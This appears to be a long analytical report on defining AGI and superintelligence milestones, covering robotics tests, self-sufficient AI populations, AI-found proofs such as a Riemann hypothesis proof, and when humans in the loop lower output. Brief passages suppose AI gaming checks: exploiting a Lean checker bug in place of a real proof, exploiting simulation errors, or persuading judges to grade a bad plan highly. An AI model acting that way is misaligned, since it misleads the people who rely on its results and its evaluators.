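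Counting physical tasks can push back predictions of when AGI will arrive. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics, and another about the first "general" AI, which does. An October 2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) gave the forecasters' combined estimates as August 2027 for the weak version and October 2033 for the full one. Robotics accounts for only part of this six-year gap, because the weak version's other tests are easier too. By mid-March 2026, the estimate for the full version had moved to September 2032, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

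To meet the robotics condition, a system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The same system must also pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine, and average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields.

The Ferrari condition is less demanding than it sounds. It applies to a system "equipped with appropriate actuators", so the testers can supply whatever arms and hands suit the job, and the system only has to succeed once. Software that succeeded once in fifty attempts, with arms that cost a million dollars, could pass. The condition therefore tests whether an AI can control a body with some skill, but not whether it could do so reliably or cheaply enough to replace a factory worker.

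### An AI population that needs nobody

Cotra avoids having to list physical tasks by describing what an AI could do with them. Her milestone is a "self-sufficient" AI population. This means a set of AI systems, together with the machines and industries that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. With hardware like today's, the population would have to do four things:

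1. **Keep running.** Robots would have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them, and replace whatever wore out.
2. **Fit more copies onto the existing chips.** The AIs could do this by making their software more efficient, but the savings would eventually run out.
3. **Build more hardware.** They would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new data centres and power plants.
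4. **Keep growing as conditions changed.** They would have to find new energy sources and raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The last of these would take new science and technology, eventually far beyond what people have achieved. Cotra accepts that existing systems are nowhere near this.

She says that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar definition of AGI in 2025. Unlike his, hers depends on how AI is deployed as well as what it can do. If AI could run power plants through robots but people still did the work, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient, because if the people died, it might not be able to build and install the robots in time.

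Cotra's definition depends on deployment, whereas Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential. She considers that dependence an advantage for forecasting. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future, not just about a definition.

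For the same reason, self-sufficiency isn't strictly a capability tier. Two countries could run the same model, and only the one with robots in its mines and power plants might have a self-sufficient population. Someone who wants a tier could ask only whether a system could do every job in the chain if it had the robots.

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years in a conversation with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

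This disagreement mixes up three separate requirements: controlling a body, having enough bodies, and running a whole supply chain. One good robot is enough to show that an AI meets the first, but it is little evidence about the other two.

### Controlling a body

Lee thinks current robots' bodies aren't good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Cotra thinks software is more likely to be the bottleneck, as she believes it was for self-driving cars.

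Several results from late 2026 support Cotra. Williams describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot evaluation company Playground, ranks language models first and second at robot control, ahead of any system designed specifically for the task. Playground also tracks five older benchmarks. Within three months, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five rose from a quarter to 43%. Better software can evidently get much more out of existing hardware.

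Hands are still a problem, however. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* discusses figures that Google DeepMind published in July 2026. A robot with a five-fingered hand screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and succeeded with a ziplock bag in 40%, while another robot with a two-fingered gripper managed precise insertion in 89.6%. These figures don't show whether the hand or its controller caused the failures. The same hand did better at unscrewing the bulb, which requires less exact alignment, so better control might be enough. Lee also grants that people could redesign machines for clumsier hands, for example with bigger knobs.

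The most impressive factory result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. One AI model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

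Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. Siemens and its partners disclosed more of these details for an earlier trial, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026). A wheeled humanoid moved containers for over eight hours, at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90%. At that pace, even a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in eight hours. Unless the robot could correct them itself, someone would have to stay nearby.

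Each trial also covered a narrow job. A robot that sorts brackets well might be unable to fit one to a car, and neither result shows how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, but in simulation. Language models controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

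Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the ten tasks. It succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. One task, pouring water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, is a small part of the coffee test. A robot in a stranger's home would also have to find the kettle, the filter and the coffee.

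The simulation shows that a model can apply what it has learned to new rooms, which the Mercedes-Benz trial doesn't. But simulated objects only approximate the way real ones slip, bend and break, and a simulated robot doesn't wear out or hurt anyone. Results on real robots are lower for the hardest tasks. On one benchmark that Playground cites, the best language model completes one in ten of them, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

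Playground calculates that the model would complete about nine in ten of the tasks within a year, for about $12 each, if progress continued at the pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter, which would still be a substantial improvement. The higher figure warrants caution because most of the recent jump came from two models released within about a week of each other.

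### Having enough bodies

Even if software could soon control a robot as well as a person controls their own body, the world would still need a lot of durable robots. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to the 100 million to one billion cheap, repairable robots he thinks would be necessary. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but she thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies.

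As a rough estimate, if factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total built would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra's ten-year forecast could therefore hold if a few million robots are enough, but if 100 million are needed, production would have to grow faster.

Durability matters just as much. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. If every robot lasted only a week, the same factories would take until the fourteenth year to have a million working at once. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries.

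Past experience supports Lee's caution. About six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has since grown a lot, but the robots are still uncommon. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected similar predictions, including one from 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away and one from 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. This record is a reason to expect delays, but we can't tell from it how long they will be, especially when the software has improved so suddenly.

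Lee also doubts that companies will want many humanoids. He argues that a machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and sturdier and can do 90% of a task, as long as someone puts a box of parts beside it. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together. BMW Group likewise says that AEON, a wheeled humanoid at its Leipzig plant, is there "to support people, not replace them", though a carmaker has an obvious reason to tell its workers this. AEON's duties include bringing materials to the line, which is close to the job Lee expects people to keep, and the robot at Mercedes-Benz was also preparing parts for the line. Lee's argument will be weaker if such trials lead to large orders, and he himself names a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he is wrong.

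### Running the supply chain

An AI population with a billion excellent robots still wouldn't be self-sufficient if it didn't know how to run a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

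Cotra's first reply is that companies will have trained AI on this tacit knowledge before then, because automating the work is profitable. Her second is that AI may become good enough at learning to work things out from textbooks and trial and error, even if it does the job badly at first. The second reply depends on an ability that AI mostly lacked when she made her forecast. In her January post, she wrote that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. The first reply is stronger, but it holds only if companies automate the work while the experts are still there to learn from, which is another reason to tie the milestone to deployment.

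Lee also questions the profit motive. Replacing the workers in a chip factory would save their salaries, but the gain might be modest if the factory didn't run much faster. He suspects that most routine tasks there are already automated and that the remaining workers mainly deal with problems. Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and their interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to expand production in the United States. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure robots would remove the bottleneck if the shortage is one of expertise.

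Cotra's argument is probably the stronger one for chip factories, where an extra unit of output is worth so much. As Collier points out, it is harder to extend to the thousands of less profitable products that those factories and their suppliers rely on. Few companies would pay to train an AI for one obscure component. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Her forecast for the robot route therefore depends on robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs cheaply. She also allows for another route, in which superintelligent AI skips most of this industry by designing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee thinks these machines could take decades to develop.

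They also disagree about how many people an almost self-sufficient AI population would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and she finds it plausible that millions of robots could reduce this to thousands. Lee thinks the leftover jobs are too scattered for that. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. He does expect that an AI could run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people.

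Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain, count the people it needs, and track how that number changes. A tier could require, for instance, that the AI population can keep growing with the work of fewer than 10,000 people. Evaluators could estimate this from staffing records and from trials in which a mine or power plant runs for months with nobody on site. Full self-sufficiency is much harder to confirm, because nobody can remove everyone from the economy to see whether the AI would continue without them.

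## Defining tasks that no human can do

The ladder's third condition requires a system to do beyond-human tasks. "Beyond human" has at least four meanings, and a system can meet one while falling far short of another.

### Four meanings of "beyond human"

| Meaning | Example | Definitions of ASI that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has done it yet | Proving the Riemann hypothesis, until November 2026 | None |
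| No individual can do it, but an organisation can | Designing and building an airliner | Bostrom's, and Morris and colleagues' "Superhuman" level |
| No organisation can do it in a reasonable time | Playing 40 good moves of chess in one second without a computer | *Keep the Future Human*'s, and that of Genewein and colleagues |
| People can't even check the result | Choosing the foreign policy most likely to keep a country at peace for fifty years | None |

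The first meaning is the weakest. A problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it, and someone may solve it next year.

The third depends heavily on the time and tools that people get. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react, and adding more players wouldn't speed up the chess game because each move depends on the last. A chess program on a phone can play it fast enough, and so could people who were allowed to use the phone. A task that no organisation can do without such tools may therefore still be poor evidence of general intelligence.

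The fourth meaning concerns checking a task rather than doing it. Any foreign minister can choose a policy, but nobody can see how the next fifty years would have gone under a different one. By contrast, finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them.

No major definition of ASI requires work that people can't check. But a system that outperformed every organisation in virtually every field would probably do a lot of such work, which would make it harder to confirm that the system had reached the tier.

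### A fixed group of people to beat

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. That is about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 30,000, this means outdoing 300,000 person-years of work in at most one year.

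The definition includes a date because the human standard rises as people get better tools and textbooks. If the experts could use the latest AI, each new model would raise the standard it had to beat. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI and use it to do the task, so they would always match it and no system could qualify. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts starting from 2010 technology couldn't build an ASI within their ten years, and no researchers had in fact built one by 2020.

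The imaginary group could still invent a great deal. In 2010, nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. By the end of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could do it for most proteins. People solved that problem within ten years, so an AI that solved it today wouldn't have shown that it could beat the group.

Nobody can hold the contest, because today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. An evaluator has to estimate how the group would have done. The group will also become easier to beat on some subjects. A system built in 2040 could draw on thirty years of science that the experts lacked, and might beat them for that reason alone. Evaluators could reduce this advantage by choosing problems that need little recent knowledge.

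The requirement for speed can't apply to every task. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever runs it. Genewein and colleagues list the pace of physical experiments among the limits on any ASI, along with the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve. A test for superintelligence has to leave out tasks that no person or machine could do.

They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which adding a large group of people to the system would make almost no difference, but they prefer the definition based on imaginary experts.

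### Measuring ability above the human level

The Legg-Hutter score is a system's weighted average reward across every task that a computer could pose, and its definition doesn't refer to people. A task's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so a task that takes 10 bits to describe counts about 1,000 times as much as one that takes 20.

This average counts tasks that people can't do the same way as any others, so a system's score can keep rising after it surpasses every human. The maximum is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates those weights as evidence comes in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

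However, nobody can compute the score or run AIXI. Critics can also object that most computable tasks have nothing to do with our world. Genewein and colleagues say that one could limit the average to tasks of current or future human interest, but this brings back the problem of choosing a list of tasks. The score supports their view that intelligence continues well above the human level, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a particular system is an ASI.

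How far ability can rise above the human level also depends on the task. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so nothing can be superhuman at it. Some AI safety researchers call a system "strongly superhuman" when it far outperforms the best people at a task. Such a system may be faster by orders of magnitude, as computers are at arithmetic, or win in ways that shock experts, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did at the board game Go. The same researchers call a system "efficient" when human advice can no longer improve its results.

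A strongly superhuman system isn't necessarily efficient. A Go program could beat every master and still occasionally make a bad move that a master would notice. A test with only tasks that no human can do might miss such weak spots, so evaluators should include some ordinary tasks.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as *open-ended* if its output stays both novel and learnable to a given observer, human or otherwise. Output is novel if the observer can't fully predict it, and learnable if studying earlier output helps the observer predict what comes later. Random noise isn't open-ended because nobody can learn from it, and neither is the ticking of a clock, which is easy to learn and soon stops being novel.

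Researchers could test whether a system is open-ended by measuring how well people predict its next results before and after studying its earlier ones. They could also ask people or language models to judge how novel and learnable the results are. The answer depends on the observer. If a system's work became too advanced for people to learn from, the system would no longer be open-ended for them, even if it was still improving. The criterion also doesn't guarantee breadth, since a system could keep inventing instructive chess openings and do nothing else.

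### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and it had no accompanying paper that a mathematician could read from start to finish.

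The next day, people who develop and use Lean certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
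3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

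People didn't have to read the proof to check it. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take one person more than 23 years of full-time work, or a team of 100 about three months. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker had checked the full proof in under half an hour.

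A group from Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, which one person could read in just over five weeks at the same speed. Within five days, a proof that only an organisation could read had become short enough for an individual. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the short version also passed all its checks.

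Reading the code is very different from understanding the argument. Rubinstein is writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Until someone finishes such a guide, people can be sure that the proof is right but can't fully explain why.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was beyond human in the first sense, since nobody had found one in 167 years. A common doubt about AI's mathematical successes is that AI might be solving only the famous problems that happen to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. A week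 before the announcement, forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035.

It is much less clear that no organisation could have settled the Riemann hypothesis. Even if 500 mathematicians had worked on it full-time since 1859, they would have spent about 83,500 person-years, less than a third of what the imaginary group of 30,000 experts would spend. The group might still have failed, because adding people doesn't speed up mathematics in proportion.

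The AI didn't find the proof alone, either. Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising starting point and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI couldn't have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician to guide it. We don't know how Claude would have done with a less gifted partner or none, so the proof, though strong evidence of what the two could do together, is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

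### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^3 operations, so doubling *n* requires eight times as many. Since 1969, mathematicians have found methods with smaller exponents, and by 2024 they had reached about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

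OpenAI claims that its AI-generated proofs show the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4 in October and a proof that no method can do better in November. If both results are correct, doubling *n* makes multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices take about 4.8 times as much work with the best possible method.

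The first step was beyond human only in the sense that nobody had done it. Within two months, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and other mathematicians had extended the result to more number systems. This shows that human mathematicians could do the mathematics, but not that they would have found the result unaided, because it is much easier to look for a proof when you know the answer.

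The second step is more likely to be something people would have struggled to do. Earlier results on the minimum amount of work had barely improved in decades and hadn't ruled out an exponent of 2. OpenAI's argument is a 111-page proof by contradiction that relies on other new papers. If a faster method existed, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows.

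OpenAI also proved the value of 9/4 in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that by 5 December an outside project had recompiled the code and two separate checkers had accepted it.

OpenAI's mathematical results seem to have depended less on human guidance than the Riemann proof did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. These results are therefore better evidence of what an AI can do with little help, though none is as famous as the Riemann proof.

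### Lattices and other cryptography

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in one is so hard that cryptographers use the problem to protect data, including against future quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that Claude had found. The papers total 541 pages and contain 132 main theorems, all checked in Lean, according to *Anthropic发布四篇格密码学论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

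The main result is a quantum attack on some lattices with extra mathematical structure. As keys get longer, the attack's difficulty grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. But at the key sizes people use, it works far less well than older attacks. Huxiu reports that breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM, an American standard for exchanging keys, this way would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits.

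A panel of outside cryptographers agrees that the attack is far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) predicts that researchers will soon improve the attack, though it isn't clear that the improvements will threaten real systems. The panel also takes Anthropic's other results as evidence that lattices without the extra structure are secure.

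Claude therefore found a theorem that cryptographers had missed, which fits the first meaning of "beyond human". Breaking ML-KEM would have been far stronger evidence of an ability that organisations lack, but the new attack doesn't enable anyone to break it.

A separate discovery may come closer. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The mathematics was flawed from the start, so anyone could in principle have noticed. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so human failure here is more informative than failure on a problem that few people have studied.

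Even so, we can't be sure that nobody had found these weaknesses before. A spy agency that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret. A mathematician at the British agency GCHQ devised RSA encryption in 1973, several years before the academics it is named after, and the government kept this secret until 1997. In fields like this, evaluators can show only that nobody has publicly reported doing a task before.

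### Grading without a human score

These results are easy to grade because checking a proof takes far less work than finding it. The evaluator doesn't need a human score for comparison, or even an expert's opinion. Many experts expected the wrong number for the matrix exponent, so their opinion would have been a bad guide.

Someone still has to read the statement that the computer checks. OpenAI's formal theorem about matrices, for example, covers only methods that don't use division, while its paper covers methods that do. Maier explains that this makes little difference to the exponent. In another case, such a gap could mean the proved theorem was much less interesting than the announcement suggested.

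Strategic advice is harder to grade. Suppose an AI advises a company to leave a market and the company does well over the next five years. The advice may have been good, or the company may have been lucky, and nobody can rerun those years to find out. Evaluators can repeat a simulated market thousands of times, but the AI may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

Persuasion is easier to measure. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI or to a skilled human advocate and count how many in each group change their minds. But the result may not apply to other audiences or subjects, and it doesn't show whether people were right to change their minds. Persuasion can also distort the grading of other tasks. If an AI has to explain its strategy to the judges, a very persuasive one could get high marks for a bad plan.

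AI may therefore become superhuman at checkable tasks well before other tasks. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise and make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, a test made up only of checkable tasks would make a system look more general than it is. Since definitions of ASI require superhuman ability at virtually everything, evaluators should report results for strategy and persuasion separately from those for checkable tasks.

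Testers can grade a task even if no person has done it. The simplest way is to build the task from its answer, as when a tester multiplies two secret primes and asks the system to find them from the product. Testers can also ask the system to predict the results of experiments that scientists have run but not published. For games and other contests, they can have systems play each other. Chess programs get their ratings this way, since people stopped being useful opponents long ago.

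A tester can estimate how long people would have taken by extrapolating from easier versions. Suppose that experts need one hour for a puzzle with 10 parts, ten hours for one with 20 and a hundred hours for one with 30. If that pattern continued, a puzzle with 100 parts would take a billion hours, or about 500,000 person-years. That is more than the imaginary group of 30,000 experts could spend in ten years. The estimate would be far too high if the experts found a better method, so it is most convincing for puzzles that people have studied for a long time.

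Using another AI as the judge is cheaper but less reliable. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, whose tasks people can do, the judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human graders did. On tasks beyond human ability, there would be no human graders to reveal such a mistake.

A workable version of the third condition could require a system to solve at least ten of twenty problems within a year, without human guidance. A panel would choose the problems from several fields, estimate how many person-years people had already spent on each, and publish the list in advance. Publishing the list would prevent a developer from announcing only its successes, and the estimates would show how close the effort already spent on each problem came to that of the imaginary experts. The test would still cover only problems whose answers someone can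 check.

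## Stating the condition that people in the loop make results worse

The ladder's first three conditions compare an AI system with people working without it. The fourth compares the system working alone with the same system working with people, and a system meets it when adding people makes the result worse. Stating this exactly requires some notation because "people" and "result" can each mean several things.

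### Output with and without people

Let Y(H,A) be an economic sector's annual output with people H and AI systems A, on a fixed budget. Then Y(H,0) is the output of people without AI, and Y(0,A) is the output of AI without people. Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) defines three milestones that compare these quantities, and Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a fourth. Both sources define their terms in words, without this notation.

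| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Y(0,A) > 0 | AI can produce something with no people |
| Parity | Y(0,A) > Y(H,0) | Removing the AI would cost more than removing the people |
| Human obsolescence | Y(0,A) ≈ Y(H,A) | People make almost no difference |
| Supremacy | Y(0,A) > Y(H,A) | Removing the people would raise output |

The condition for parity is equivalent to what parity means. Removing the AI reduces Y by Y(H,A) − Y(H,0), and removing the people reduces it by Y(H,A) − Y(0,A). The first reduction is larger exactly when Y(0,A) is larger than Y(H,0).

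Some invented figures show how a sector might pass through these stages.

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Both | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 10 | 0 | 15 | −100% |
| Just after adequacy | 10 | 1 | 20 | −95% |
| After parity | 10 | 60 | 90 | −33% |
| After supremacy | 10 | 400 | 380 | +5% |

In the third row, AI alone produces six times as much as people alone, but removing the people would still reduce output by a third. The sector gains from removing them only in the last row.

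In April 2026, Cotra thought every major sector was still in the first row. In farming, for example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without farmers. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

Anyone who uses these milestones has to settle some details, including how long a system must run without people. Some factories can already run overnight with nobody inside, so they would count as adequate if the period were a single night. Cotra expected that AI agents left to do AI research alone would get badly stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. A period of a year is long enough to reveal such a failure.

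The condition also depends on where the sector ends. It applies only to people inside the sector, so AI could reach supremacy in AI research while people still ran the power stations that supplied it. This is a much weaker requirement than the self-sufficient AI population that Cotra describes elsewhere.

"AI alone" also means everything AI systems can do together. A sector needs thousands of jobs to fit together, and testing one agent on one job reveals little about whether AI systems can manage that. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on agents passing thresholds of coordination as well as on their individual skills. A sector could therefore stay below adequacy even if AI could do each of its jobs separately.

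H is the trickiest detail to define. It has to be a stated group of people in a stated role, such as the current staff, or one engineer who must approve every design. If a manager could instead choose to employ nobody whenever staff made results worse, Y(H,A) could never be lower than Y(0,A), and supremacy would be impossible by definition.

Parity implies adequacy, but supremacy doesn't always imply parity. Suppose that people alone produce 10, AI alone produces 5, and the two interfere with each other so much that together they produce 4. Removing the people would raise output to 5, but removing the AI would raise it to 10. To rule out such cases, a tier based on supremacy should also require parity.

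### How people can lower the result

A person who always accepts the AI's answer, takes no time and costs nothing can't make the result worse. Cotra notes that in chess, a human-AI team can still draw against an AI if the human defers on every move. Supremacy therefore requires that people make results worse by adding expense, causing delay or wrongly overriding the AI.

Expense matters because the budget is fixed. Suppose a company has $1 million a year, a reviewer costs $100,000, and an AI does each task for $1. The company can buy a million tasks without the reviewer or 900,000 with one, so the reviewer has to make the average task about 11% more valuable to justify the cost. If the AI's price falls to ten cents a task, the required improvement is the same, but the reviewer has to achieve it across nine million tasks in the same working hours.

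Approval delays reduce output most when each step depends on the one before. If an AI takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, each step takes eleven minutes and output falls by 91%. Requiring approval for only one step in ten would still halve the speed. But if the AI can work on other projects while it waits, the company may lose very little output.

Wrong overrides are less obvious, because a reviewer whose error rates stay the same can go from helpful to harmful as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 1% of the right ones. That removes ten errors and adds about ten, so the total barely changes. If a better AI gets only four decisions wrong, the same reviewer corrects two of them but still mistakenly reverses about ten right ones, so the total rises from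 four errors to about twelve.

If the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the AI's wrong decisions and spoils a share *f* of its right ones, the reviewer improves results only when the AI's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*). Here that is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. If an AI's mistake can crash an aircraft and a reviewer's mistake only delays one, the reviewer may be worth keeping even when the AI's error rate is well below 2%. With the better AI, the reviewer adds about five errors for each one corrected, so the reviewer is still useful if the corrected errors would have been more than five times as harmful as the added ones.

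A reviewer who knew both rates would also stop overriding the AI once it passed the break-even point. Overrides therefore cause losses only when people misjudge their own reliability or when a rule forces them to decide for themselves.

Cotra's definition of supremacy includes cost. Her chess comparison measures games won per dollar, and she describes supremacy as the point where people are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them "or the cost of the food they need to stay alive". An evaluator can learn more by making the comparison twice, once paying people from the budget and once treating their time as free. If removing people raises output only in the first case, they contribute something, but less than they cost. If it also raises output in the second, their contribution itself does harm. The second finding is much stronger and closer to what people usually mean when they say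 that a human in the loop makes things worse.

### The objection from comparative advantage

Economists typically argue that a person who is worse than a machine at every task can still add value, because the benefit of dividing work depends on how much of one thing each producer gives up to make another.

Hendrickson (2026) illustrates this in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* with two people who grow food. If Betty spends all her time on one crop, she can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas. Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up four. Adam therefore has a "comparative advantage" in carrots.

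Suppose Adam and Betty want eight carrots. Betty alone would spend 80% of her time on the carrots and could grow one banana in the rest. If Adam grows the carrots, she can grow five bananas, four more than she could alone.

If Betty is an AI and cooperation has no overhead, the argument is correct that supremacy will never arrive, since there will always be some task at which people are least bad.

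But coordination usually takes time. In an eight-hour day, Adam saves Betty 6 hours and 24 minutes, so he is worth having unless explaining the job and correcting his mistakes takes her longer than that. If Betty becomes 100 times as productive at both crops, she still gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, so the comparative advantages don't change. But she can now grow the eight carrots herself in less than four minutes. If dealing with Adam takes her five minutes, they will have more food without him.

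An economist could answer that an AI might also become 100 times faster at giving instructions. The time needed to instruct Adam would then shrink along with the benefit of his help, so he would still be worth having. But the AI couldn't shorten the time Adam takes, and might have to wait for him. The objection is therefore strongest for work that people can do separately, as Adam can in his own field, and weakest for work in which each step depends on the previous one, such as a sequence of experiments.

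Hendrickson's example also has only one Betty. Adam is useful because her time is limited, but a company that wants more AI labour can run more copies. On a fixed budget, Adam is worth hiring only if he contributes more than the extra copies his wage would buy. He may do so if chips are scarce and AI is expensive. But comparative advantage guarantees only that he is worth hiring at some wage, which might be too low to live on.

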